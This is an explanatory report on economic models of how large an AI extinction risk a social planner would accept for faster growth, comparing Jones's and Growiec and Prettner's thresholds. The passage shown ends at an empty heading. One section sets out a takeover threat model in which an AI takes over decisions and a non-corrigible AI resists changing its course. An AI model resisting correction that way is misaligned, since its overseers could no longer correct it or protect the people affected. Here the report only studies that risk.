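# When a Social Planner Would Refuse Transformative AI: The Economics of Small Extinction Risks

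## What does the planner decide, and by what rule?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Techno-optimists expect it to raise economic growth from about 2% a year to 10%, 30% or more. Others fear that humans would lose control of it and everyone would die. A few economists have modelled both possibilities together to calculate how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the growth. Most of the numbers come from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) and *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). Depending on the assumptions, the largest acceptable risk in these papers ranges from little more than one in a million to more than one in three.

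In both papers, a social planner makes the decision. This is an imagined decision-maker who acts for everyone and maximizes total expected welfare. Economists use this device to work out what would be best for people as a whole before asking who would actually decide.

### The refusal threshold

The planner decides whether to deploy transformative AI. Without it, the economy keeps growing at its ordinary rate, and the total welfare of everyone from now on is W0. If the planner deploys it, then with probability 1 − p it goes well and total welfare is WA, which is larger than W0. With probability p, everyone dies at once and welfare from then on is zero.

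The planner uses expected utility to compare a certainty with a gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines this as the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Its example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking the umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Getting wet has utility 0 and being dry with free hands has utility 10, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should therefore take it.

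By the same arithmetic deployment is worth (1 − p) × WA + p × 0. The planner deploys if

(1 − p) × WA ≥ W0

and the highest risk that satisfies this condition is the refusal threshold:

p* = 1 − W0/WA = (WA − W0)/WA

The threshold p* is the gain from a successful deployment divided by total welfare if deployment succeeds. Suppose success would raise total welfare by 10%, from 100 on the safe path to 110. Then p* is 10/110, or 9.1%. At a 5% risk of extinction, expected welfare from deployment is 0.95 × 110 = 104.5, so the planner deploys. At a 15% risk, it is 93.5, so the planner refuses. The threshold is slightly below 10% because extinction would destroy the extra 10 as well as the original 100. If success doubled total welfare, p* would be 50%.

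This formula covers a one-off risk of extinction at the moment of deployment. A continuing risk, which recurs every year afterwards, instead lowers WA itself, because even a future that starts well may end in any later year.

The planner has no rivals who might deploy first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the case with rivals as a race. The planner also doesn't have to deal with politics, though Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that Jones's later work on safety spending leaves open who would act for society. Finally, the planner knows the probability p, but the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) warns that it may be impossible to specify such probabilities in the ordinary actuarial sense.

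### Flow utility, and why death needs a value

W0 and WA are sums of flow utility, the welfare a person gets from one year of life at a given level of consumption. In most economic problems, everyone stays alive whatever the policy, so only differences in utility between consumption levels matter. Here everyone could die, so the planner has to know how much better living at today's standard is than being dead.

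The substantive assumption is how much better a year of ordinary life is than death. Setting the value of death at zero is a convenience and does not settle this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option is best. If extinction had some other value WE, the threshold would be (WA − W0)/(WA − WE), and adding the same constant to all three values would not change it.

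The standard function has a separate term for it:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is yearly consumption, and the curvature, γ, determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. (Growiec and Prettner write θ for γ.) Each time consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if γ is 1, three quarters if γ is 2, and seven eighths if γ is 3. When γ is 1, the logarithmic case, every doubling adds the same amount of utility, so utility rises slowly but without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so flow utility has a ceiling, ū. Economists call such utility bounded, which it is whenever γ is above 1.

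The utility function needs the constant ū because, with γ above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative at every level of consumption. If ū were left out and death had a utility of zero, every possible life would be worse than death, and the planner would welcome extinction. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which studies when households would veto AI development whose losses they cannot insure against, combines zero utility for extinction with negative utility at every level of consumption. This suits the paper's purpose because it makes a veto harder to derive, and the paper derives one anyway. But a higher extinction risk weakens the case for a veto in that model, which makes it unsuitable for working out how much extinction risk is tolerable.

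Growiec and Prettner set the zero point of utility at subsistence, the minimum consumption a person needs to survive. They measure consumption c in multiples of that minimum and use the utility function (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), which is zero when c = 1. This is the standard function with ū set to 1/(γ − 1). Jones instead chooses ū to match what people pay to avoid small risks of death. When γ is 2, the two methods give a year of life the same value only if people today consume seven times the subsistence minimum.

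### The value of a statistical life and of a life-year

Jones's choice of ū is based on evidence about the value of a statistical life, which governments use to judge safety rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains it with an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. It sums up what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, and the agency stresses that it does not measure what a group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

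Jones turns this into the value of a life-year by division. A 40-year-old American with a statistical life worth $10 million can expect about 40 more years, which makes $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption, and this ratio is v. In terms of the utility function,

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u′(c) is the welfare from one more dollar of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts a year's welfare into dollars, and dividing again by c converts the dollars into years of consumption. If every dollar were worth as much as the last, v would be 1. It is higher because the first few thousand dollars, which buy food and shelter, matter far more than the last few thousand, and only someone who is alive gets the benefit of either.

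Jones's dollar figures are now old, but the ratio still holds. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. Consumption per person that year was $61,285, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures per capita*. Spreading the $14.2 million over 40 years and dividing by consumption per person gives a v of 5.8.

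The method of division matters more than the year of the figures. Dividing by 40 treats a year of life at 79 as worth the same today as a year at 41. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, which sets the figures for the US Department of Health and Human Services, discounts later years at 3%. This reduces the 40.7 years remaining at age 40 to 23.1, so a statistical life of $14.1 million comes to $611,000 per life-year, or about ten years of consumption. At a 7% discount rate, the figure is $1,030,000, or about 17 years of consumption. The value of a statistical life is also uncertain. Kearsley gives a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million, which by Jones's simple division puts v anywhere from under 3 to almost 9. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, divides the older $10 million by 2023 consumption of $56,000 and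 so values a person's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each of 40 years. Six is therefore a reasonable central figure for v, though the true value could be considerably higher or lower.

The figure is also American. In the standard function, v rises with consumption when γ is 1 or more, so the same calculation gives a poorer person a lower v and a greater willingness to gamble. The figure is also based on payments for small risks, up to about 1 in 1,000 a year in the EPA's regulations. The planner can apply the result to a larger gamble because, under expected utility theory, a 10% chance of losing a life counts for exactly a hundred times as much as a 0.1% chance. Payments for small risks can't show whether people's actual attitudes to large risks scale this way.

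### Adding up the years

The planner calculates W0 and WA by adding up the flow utility of everyone alive in each future year, usually giving later years less weight. Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. Births lower the overall discount rate by adding people who will enjoy the later years, while deaths raise it. Jones's effective discount rate, r, therefore equals ρ minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Other dangers to humanity also raise the rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives a social discount rate from survival and births alone, which equals the death rate plus the yearly extinction risk minus the birth rate.

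At a discount rate of r, a constant flow utility u that lasts forever is worth u/r, the same as 1/r years of u without discounting. Jones uses a baseline r of 2%, so the whole future is worth about 50 undiscounted years. Growiec and Prettner try rates from 0.2% to 5%, which correspond to 500 and 20 years.

With these pieces the threshold follows from consumption alone. Measure consumption so that today's level is 1, and let a year of life be worth 6. With γ at 2, ū must then be 7, because 7 − 1 = 6. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that consumption never grows on the safe path, and that successful deployment doubles it at once and for good. Flow utility rises from 6 to 7 − 1/2 = 6.5. At an effective discount rate of 2%, W0 is 6 × 50 = 300 for each person and WA is 6.5 × 50 = 325, so p* is 25/325, or 7.7%. The same sum for other curvatures gives:

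| Curvature γ | ū | Flow utility today | Flow utility after doubling | Ceiling | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 | 6 | 6.69 | none | 10.4% |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6.50 | 7 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.375 | 6.5 | 5.9% |

A higher value of life lowers the threshold. If a year of life were worth ten years of consumption, as in Kearsley's figure at 3%, p* would fall from 7.7% to 4.8% when γ is 2. The discount rate makes no difference in this example because consumption is constant on both paths, so the factor of 50 cancels. The discount rate would matter if consumption grew over time.

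### Two ways to refuse a tiny risk

Some published thresholds are so low that the planner in effect refuses any risk. This can happen for two different reasons.

One reason a planner might refuse a small extinction risk is that welfare if AI succeeds (WA) is barely higher than welfare on the safe path (W0), with both finite. If success would add one part in ten thousand to total welfare, the planner refuses any risk above about one in ten thousand. With bounded utility, this can happen even when AI makes people enormously rich, because people on the safe path may already be close to maximum utility.

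The other is that the safe future has infinite value and deployment would make that value finite. An endless stream of positive utility has an infinite sum if the planner does not discount it. The sum can be infinite even with discounting, if utility grows fast enough. In Growiec and Prettner's model, this happens when the discount rate is no higher than (1 − γ) times the growth rate. With γ at 0.7 and ordinary growth of 1.75%, the threshold is 0.525%, so W0 is infinite for a planner who discounts at 0.2%. If AI would bring fast growth and then certain extinction on a fixed date, total utility before that date would be finite, so the planner would refuse however distant the date was. The planner does not need the formula for p* here, because the comparison is between an infinite value and a finite one.

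A one-off risk would not produce the same refusal. If deployment carries a 1% chance of extinction, there is still a 99% chance of an infinite future, so the expected value is still infinite. Growiec and Prettner mark such cases "not defined" because both options have the same infinite value and the rule cannot rank them. The planner would refuse on these grounds only if deployment made extinction certain or brought a continuing risk high enough to make that value finite.

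An infinite value under AI has the opposite effect. If γ stays at 0.7 but the discount rate rises to 1%, the safe path has a finite value, while 5% growth under AI is still fast enough to make WA infinite. The planner then deploys AI at any risk short of certain extinction.

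## Why can a small risk of extinction outweigh very fast growth?

A planner can turn down very fast growth even when every value in the calculation is finite. Jones shows this with two models in his 2023 working paper, which came out in the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). In one model the planner chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. In the other the planner makes a single yes-or-no decision and faces a one-off risk. Successful AI makes people richer in both, but they live no longer than before. (Jones finds far higher thresholds when AI also cuts death rates.)

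### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose that consumption per person grows at rate g while the AI runs, and that each year of use carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years of use, consumption per person has risen from c0 to c0 × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies the timing by assuming that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. T therefore measures how much the planner uses the AI, with "years" serving only as a convenient unit.

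With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c), where c = c0 × e^(gT)

To find the best T, the planner considers one more year of use. It brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs each person δ × u(c) in every future year. It also raises consumption by g × c, and since an extra dollar is worth u′(c), the gain is g × c × u′(c). The planner keeps going as long as

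g × c × u′(c) ≥ δ × u(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) leaves g/δ on the left and u(c)/(u′(c) × c) on the right. The right-hand side is v, the value of a life-year in years of consumption. The planner therefore stops at the consumption level c* where

v(c*) = g/δ

Jones calls g/δ the AI benefit-cost ratio. The rule does not include the number of people or the discount rate, because a larger or longer future raises the possible loss and gain in the same proportion.

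Jones sets g at 10% a year, a deliberately generous figure. He tries 1% and 2% for δ, values he calls "completely made up". The value of a life-year starts at 6.

With δ at 1%, the ratio is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1, v under logarithmic utility is 6 + log c, so log c has to rise by 4 and consumption by a factor of e^4, or about 55. At 10% growth that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. By comparison, income per person in the United States has risen about 18-fold since 1870. In a 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy, an online series at Princeton, Jones likened the 55-fold gain to the growth of the past 2,000 years.

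When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, only 57% above its starting value, so the planner stops after four and a half years. When γ is 3, v equals 6.5c² − 0.5, and the planner stops even sooner.

| Curvature γ | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of use if δ = 1% | Total extinction risk if δ = 1% | Years of use if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 0 |
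| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

With 10% growth and a δ of 2%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5. The planner never starts, because a year of life is already worth more than that. Jones sets v to 6 at today's consumption in all three cases, so curvature doesn't affect this decision. The planner refuses to start whenever the risk exceeds 10%/6, or about 1.7% per year of use. Below that rate, curvature determines how long the planner uses the AI.

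The value of γ also determines how the planner responds when AI becomes safer. If the yearly extinction risk δ falls from 1% to 0.5%, the planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 50%. This total is higher than at a δ of 1% because the planner runs the safer AI for so much longer. With γ at 2, the planner stops after 11 years, when consumption has tripled and the total risk has reached 5.3%. No combination of growth and yearly risk in this model would make that planner accept a total risk above about 5.4%.

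### What changes as people get richer

When γ is 2, flow utility today is 6 and its ceiling is 7, so even unlimited wealth would raise people's yearly welfare from consumption by only 17%. When γ is 3, the gain would be 8%. Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that people need more years to enjoy the high living standards they already have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

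Meanwhile, the value of a life-year rises. With γ at 2, doubling a person's consumption raises v from 6 to 13. Since a year of consumption is also twice as large, the amount they would pay for a year of life grows more than fourfold. Most of this increase comes from the falling value of an extra dollar, and very little from life getting better. So with each year of AI-driven growth, the planner risks the same lives for a smaller improvement in them.

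With logarithmic utility, the same doubling would raise v only from 6 to 6.7. Because v rises so slowly, a planner with this utility keeps accepting the risk of extinction for decades.

The idea predates the debate about AI. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) applied it to technologies that save or threaten lives, such as vaccines and nuclear power. Under standard preferences, the value of life may rise faster than consumption, in which case a society does best to prioritize safety and grow more slowly than it could.

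Rich and poor people should therefore disagree about AI even if they agree on every fact. If γ is 2 and growth is 10%, someone with half the average American's consumption has a v of 2.5 and would want to start the AI at any risk up to 4% per year of use, while someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse above 0.8%. Jones's examples are people in the poorest countries and people on low incomes in the United States, who would be rational to take gambles that a rich person turns down. A planner who uses average American consumption will therefore refuse risks that many people elsewhere would accept for themselves, provided the gains reached them.

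### A single gamble

In the second model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI. Adopting it raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year forever, unless the one-off risk comes true and everyone dies at the start. The effective discount rate is 2%.

With γ above 1, flow utility always falls short of its ceiling by c^(1−γ)/(γ−1). As consumption grows at rate g, this shortfall shrinks at the rate (γ−1)g. Adding up all future years at the discount rate r gives, for each person alive today,

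W(g) = ū/r − 1/(γ−1) × 1/(r + (γ−1)g)

Here ū/r is the value of a future spent entirely at the ceiling, and the rest of the formula subtracts what people lose while they are below it.

When γ is 2, ū is 7, and a future at the ceiling is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The total shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 on the safe path and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 under AI, so W0 is 325 and WA is 341.7. Growing five times as fast forever therefore raises total welfare by about 5%, and the refusal threshold p* is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

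Even faster growth changes little. At 30% a year, WA is 346.9 and p* is 6.3%. Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI delivers infinite consumption immediately. The shortfall then disappears, so WA is 350 and p* is 25/350, or 7.1%. The table gives his results for three curvatures, with an added row for 1.5 calculated from the same formula.

| Curvature γ | p* with 10% growth | p* with immediate infinite consumption |
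|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The 93% needs some care. Utility does have a ceiling when γ is 1.01, but the ceiling is 106, almost 18 times today's level. To get even halfway there, people would need about 4 × 10^27 times as much consumption as they have now. The figure therefore depends on consumption being literally infinite. (When γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption.)

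For a singularity, the formula for the threshold splits into two factors:

p* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × r/(r + (γ−1)g0)

where g0 is growth on the safe path. With γ at 2 the factors are 1/7 and 1/2. People today lack one seventh of the maximum flow utility, and ordinary growth of 2% would make up half of that, once later years are discounted. AI can supply only the other half, and half of one seventh is 7.1%. If the safe economy never grew, the threshold would be twice as high. Part of the planner's caution therefore comes from the fact that people will get much richer anyway, only later. The same formula shows the threshold falling to zero as r does.

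Growiec and Prettner find a similar pattern in a model where the danger increases as the economy grows. When γ is above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

### How curved is utility?

In the one-off model with 10% growth, the threshold is 36% when γ is 1 and 4.9% when γ is 2. The threshold therefore depends heavily on γ, which economists have usually estimated for other purposes.

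Some of the evidence on γ comes from working hours. If the value of an extra dollar fell quickly as people grew richer, people whose wages rose would have little use for the additional money and would cut their hours sharply. *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty, 2006) uses this relationship to infer γ from studies of labour supply. The working-paper version, *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, uses thirty-three such studies. The mean estimate is about 1. If γ were above 2, people would cut their hours more sharply than the studies show.

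Other estimates of γ come from data on saving and investment. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 of them from 92 studies of how people's spending moves with the returns on their assets. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish higher estimates, they put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also found that economists who pick a value for their models pick higher ones than the data support, which is a reason for some caution about using 2 and 3 as the standard alternatives to logarithmic utility. In Jones's one-off model with 10% growth, the highest acceptable extinction risk would be about one in three if γ is 1, but only 0.3% if γ is 7.

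The disagreement is partly about what γ describes. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell points out that people who choose between stocks and bonds act as if γ were high, because they accept much lower returns in exchange for safety. But when they decide how much to save, they act as if γ were low, since they put money aside even though they expect to be richer later and to need it less. The standard function uses the same γ for both decisions.

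None of these choices involves a risk to life. Trammell argues in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that more data of the same kind cannot fix this. Investment choices show how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer, at a given moment. Saving shows how the value of an extra dollar changes from one year to the next. Neither shows how much better being alive is than being dead, or whether that gap is growing. Two people could get the same utility from consumption while one of them also gets a little more out of being alive each year, regardless of spending. They would save and invest in the same way, but that person would have more and more to lose by dying.

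This affects Jones's calculation less than it may seem, because his starting value of 6 for v comes from payments to avoid death. He uses γ to determine how v changes as people get richer, which can be tested. In the standard function, a 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a life-year by γ + 1/v percent. With v at 6, that is about 1.2% for logarithmic utility and 2.2% when γ is 2.

Economists have measured something very close to this, called the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life. It is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) reviews the estimates. Most comparisons between people or countries give 0.5 to 1, and surveys that ask people directly often give less. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) found about 1.0 in poorer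 countries and 0.55 in richer ones. Studies that follow one population over time give higher figures, with 1.5 to 2.0 for American workers between 1940 and 1980 and 3.0 for the Chinese city of Chengdu between 2005 and 2016.

Treating these elasticities as if they applied to a life-year and to consumption, the one-off model with 10% growth turns them into very different thresholds:

| Income elasticity | Implied γ | p* |
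|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 14% |
| 2.0 | 1.83 | 6% |
| 3.0 | 2.83 | 2% |

An elasticity below 1 would weaken Jones's argument further. The value of life would then rise more slowly than consumption, so v would fall as people got richer, and the rich would be more willing than the poor to risk extinction for faster growth.

It is not obvious which figures deserve more trust. In Taiwan between 1982 and 1997, the estimated value of a statistical life rose fivefold while household earnings rose by 60%, which suggests an elasticity of at least 2. But workers choose how much risk they face when they choose their jobs, and when Hammitt and colleagues allowed for this, the elasticity fell to between two thirds and one. They think the same problem may affect the American estimate. Low elasticities, however, are hard to reconcile with the γ values of 2 to 7 from finance, because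 in conventional theory the elasticity should be higher than γ. No single γ fits all the evidence. The payments people make to protect their lives are the evidence closest to the planner's question, and they mostly favour greater tolerance of risk than Jones's cautious cases.

### Could new goods raise the ceiling?

Even a perfect estimate of γ would describe only the goods that people can buy today. Trammell's talk illustrates this with an imaginary Golden Horde, a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that more horses make people better off, but only up to a limit. A middle-class American today is arguably above that limit and would not trade places with a member of the Horde, however many horses that person owned. New products raised the limit by offering things that no quantity of the older goods could replace. Not every new product does this; a loaf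 twice the size, for example, gives people nothing that two old loaves did not.

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) estimates how fast lifetime utility has grown. Utility from each good has a ceiling, but total utility is the sum over all goods, so it can keep rising as people invent more of them. One of the paper's examples is the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth. The value of a statistical life equals the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of an extra dollar. Lifetime utility therefore grows at the growth rate of the value of a statistical life, minus the rate at which the utility of an extra dollar falls. That second rate is the interest rate minus the rate of time preference. From 1940 to 2024, the American value of a statistical life grew by 6.0% a year in current dollars. With an interest rate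 of 4.7% and time preference of 1%, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, which makes it about seven times as high as in 1940. Another series for the value of life gives a factor of five. Applying a fixed utility function to consumption growth gives a factor of only about two.

If that estimate is right, Americans have been nowhere near a fixed ceiling, which weakens a premise of Jones's earlier paper. But the estimate depends heavily on the period and the interest rate. Trammell and Jones find that all of the gain came before 1980 and that lifetime utility has fallen by about 0.5% a year since. If the right interest rate were four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940.

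New goods raise the threshold only if AI would bring them sooner than they would otherwise arrive. In the earlier case, where γ is 2 and the ceiling is 7, suppose that new inventions will one day add another 7 to everyone's yearly welfare. If they arrive in a hundred years with or without AI, p* is 4.3%, slightly lower than before, because the safe future has become more valuable too. If AI brings them in ten years while the safe path still takes a hundred, p* rises to 41%, even though γ is still 2.

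Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, considers how large such a speed-up could be. If robots could do everything people do a hundred times faster, they might produce the inventions of the next thousand years in ten. He finds this argument powerful but not conclusive, since some research may be impossible to split among many workers at once. He also shows that measured growth is a poor guide to the benefit. In one example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, whose supply grows by 1% a year. As people shift their spending towards music, measured growth falls towards 1%, although everyone is better off than with food alone. Growth of 10% in Jones's model could likewise mean a large increase in goods people already have or a smaller supply of goods they have never had, and the planner should risk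 far more for the new goods.

New kinds of life could also raise the ceiling. Jones's figure of 7 comes from what Americans today pay for safety, and it need not apply to digital minds or to people whom technology had made capable of more enjoyment. If a successful AI transition made everyone's years just 10% better than the present ceiling allows, and the safe path never did, p* would rise from 4.9% to 13.7%. No one can estimate that 10% from wages or insurance premiums, because those reflect how much people value the kinds of lives they have now.

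## Why do published thresholds range from several percent to one in a hundred thousand?

With γ at 2, Jones's planner accepts a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Jakub Growiec reported a much lower threshold in his February 2026 seminar slides, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In the model he built with Klaus Prettner, a planner with the same γ would refuse any risk above one in a hundred thousand, even for growth of 30% a year. In April 2026, Growiec and Prettner revised their paper and made 1.5 the baseline value of γ. Their headline threshold rose to 0.28%, about 240 times as high, although the one-off calculation was otherwise unchanged.

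### Four steps to extinction

Growiec and Prettner break the risk of extinction into four steps, each with its own probability. Transformative AI arrives within some chosen period with probability p1. If it arrives, it takes over with probability p2, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. The probability that its goals are then misaligned with human flourishing is p3. In the fourth step, people die out because the AI uses the energy and other resources they need to live, even if it does not aim to harm them.

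An AI with good goals can also cause extinction later. Its rapid growth might release a pollutant, for example, whose danger becomes clear only after decades. A corrigible AI, one whose goals can still change as new facts come in, would alter course. A non-corrigible AI would resist the change and carry on. The probability that a well-aligned AI is non-corrigible is p4. Adding the early and late routes to extinction gives

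p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

A planner can't decide from p(doom) alone, because two cases with similar p(doom) can have very different chances of a takeover that goes well, which the paper calls cornucopia. If all four probabilities are 50%, misalignment contributes 12.5% and the later loss of corrigibility 6.25%, so p(doom) is about 19% and the chance of cornucopia is 6%. If instead AI is certain to arrive, takes over with probability 80%, and has a 10% chance of failing at each of the last two steps, p(doom) is 15% and the chance of cornucopia is 65%.

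In the model, growth explodes only if AI takes over. Production needs hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions. Software includes human thought as well as computer programs. As long as some of the thinking requires people, this limits growth to its historical rate of about 1.75% a year. Once AI can do all the thinking, output can grow as fast as computers and robots accumulate, which Growiec and Prettner put at 20% to 30% a year. That thinking includes management and political decisions, so they conclude that growth this fast requires handing those decisions to AI. In their model, transformative AI that never took over would speed up growth somewhat and carry no extinction risk.

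Their thresholds therefore apply to p3, the risk of extinction once a takeover happens. They are also thresholds for p(doom) only if p1 and p2 are both 1. If deployment led to a takeover half the time and to ordinary growth otherwise, the planner would still accept a p3 of up to 0.28%, which would make the overall probability of extinction at most 0.14%.

### What the planner accepts at the baseline

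With consumption C in multiples of subsistence, flow utility in the model is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), so its ceiling is 2 when γ is 1.5. The baseline has 30% growth under AI and a discount rate of 3%. (The authors cite Chetty, among others, in support of a γ of 1.5, though the mean estimate in Chetty's study was about 1.)

With these numbers, total welfare is 66.43 on the safe path and 66.62 if AI succeeds. Dividing the gain by 66.62 gives the threshold of 0.28%. One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%, but the paper's table lists the probability as 0.0028, and its discussion correctly gives 0.28%.

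Growiec and Prettner also find that the baseline planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. This is the same result in another form. At a discount rate of 3%, the years after the 196th carry 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, so losing them for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

The planner is more tolerant of a later loss of corrigibility. In this scenario there is a 0.003% risk of extinction at takeover, and a non-corrigible AI kills everyone after 50 years. The planner accepts a p4 of up to 1.2%. The years after the 50th carry 22% of the total weight, so extinction then is 22% as bad as immediate extinction, and the planner can accept about 4.5 times the probability.

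In the last scenario, the danger grows with the economy. The yearly extinction risk is ε × log C, where C is consumption and ε measures how dangerous growth is, so exponential growth in consumption raises the risk by the same amount every year. The authors conclude that the planner would never deploy such an AI, though a note to their table allows for an acceptable ε too close to zero for their numerical method to find. "Never" is a slight exaggeration, because a direct calculation from their equation shows that the planner would accept an ε of up to about 0.000004. At that value, the risk could start at about 1 in 23,000 a year and rise by a little over one in a million each year. When the authors cap the yearly risk, the planner accepts the AI only if the cap is 0.0088% or lower.

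These thresholds all depend on γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the one-off threshold is 45%. When γ is 2, it is 0.00115%, or one in 87,000, which the February slides rounded to one in a hundred thousand.

### Where the gap comes from

The two models use the same kind of utility function but different values for growth with AI, growth without it, the discount rate and the value of a life-year. The next table starts from Jones's threshold for a γ of 2 and replaces his numbers one at a time with those of Growiec and Prettner. The recalculations here and below are original to this report and use only the formulas already given.

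| Change, with γ at 2 | p* |
|---|---|
| Jones's model | 4.9% |
| AI growth of 30% instead of 10% | 6.3% |
| Safe growth of 1.75% instead of 2% | 6.8% |
| Discount rate of 3% instead of 2% | 7.8% |
| A life-year worth 47,000 years of consumption instead of 6 | 0.00115% |

The first three changes raise the threshold by more than half. The last divides it by about 6,800.

The figure of 47,000 does not appear in the paper as a value of life, but it follows from the results. With logarithmic utility, total welfare is (log C0)/r + g/r², where C0 is consumption today, g is the growth rate and r is the discount rate. The threshold is then

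p* = ((gAI − g0)/r) / (log C0 + gAI/r) = 9.42 / (log C0 + 10)

where gAI is 30% and g0 is 1.75%. The paper's table gives 0.4536 for this case, so log C0 must be 10.76, and C0 is about 47,000. The same starting point also reproduces the paper's thresholds for the other two curvatures, 0.28% and 0.00115%.

In other words, people today consume 47,000 times the amount at which life is worth nothing. For this utility function the value of a life-year is

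v = (C0^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1), or log C0 when γ = 1

so a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption when γ is 1, about 430 when γ is 1.5 and about 47,000 when γ is 2, against Jones's 6.

When v is high, growth from AI can add very little to utility. If γ is 1.5 and v is 430, people already get 99.5% of the highest possible flow utility, so growth could raise it by at most about half a percent. If v is 6 instead, they get 75%, and growth could raise it by up to a third.

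To see how this affects the threshold, we can measure in units of today's shortfall from the ceiling. The ceiling is 1 + (γ−1)v units high, and by Jones's formula the average shortfall over the discounted future is r/(r + (γ−1)g). With γ at 1.5, this average is 0.774 units on the safe path and 0.167 under AI. AI therefore brings people 0.607 units closer to the ceiling on average, whatever v is.

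If v is 6, the utility ceiling is 4 units. Average utility under AI is then 4 − 0.167 = 3.833, and the gain from AI is 0.607, so the threshold p* is 0.607/3.833, or 16%. If v is 430, the ceiling is about 217 units, and the same gain gives a threshold of 0.28%. With γ at 2, the gain is 0.541 units. Dividing it by 6.91 gives a threshold of 7.8%, and dividing it by 47,000 gives 0.00115%.

The evidence on the value of a statistical life supports a v of anywhere from about 3 to 17 . With the growth and discount rates of Growiec and Prettner, the thresholds across that range are:

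| Value of a life-year (v) | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 26% | 14% |
| 6 | 59% | 16% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 47% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 17 | 35% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Implied by their model (11, 430 and 47,000) | 45% | 0.28% | 0.00115% |

For logarithmic utility, the two papers are nearly consistent, since a v of 11 is well within the range of the evidence. For the higher curvatures, even a v of 17 gives a threshold of several percent.

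The paper concludes that its results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, but much of that sensitivity comes from the value of life, v. In the paper's utility function, the risk-aversion parameter γ controls both how quickly extra consumption loses value and how much better life is than death. Raising γ from 1.5 to 2 therefore multiplies v by more than 100 and lowers the threshold by a factor of about 240. If v is held at 6, the same change in γ only halves the threshold.

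### Is a year of life worth 6 years of consumption or 430?

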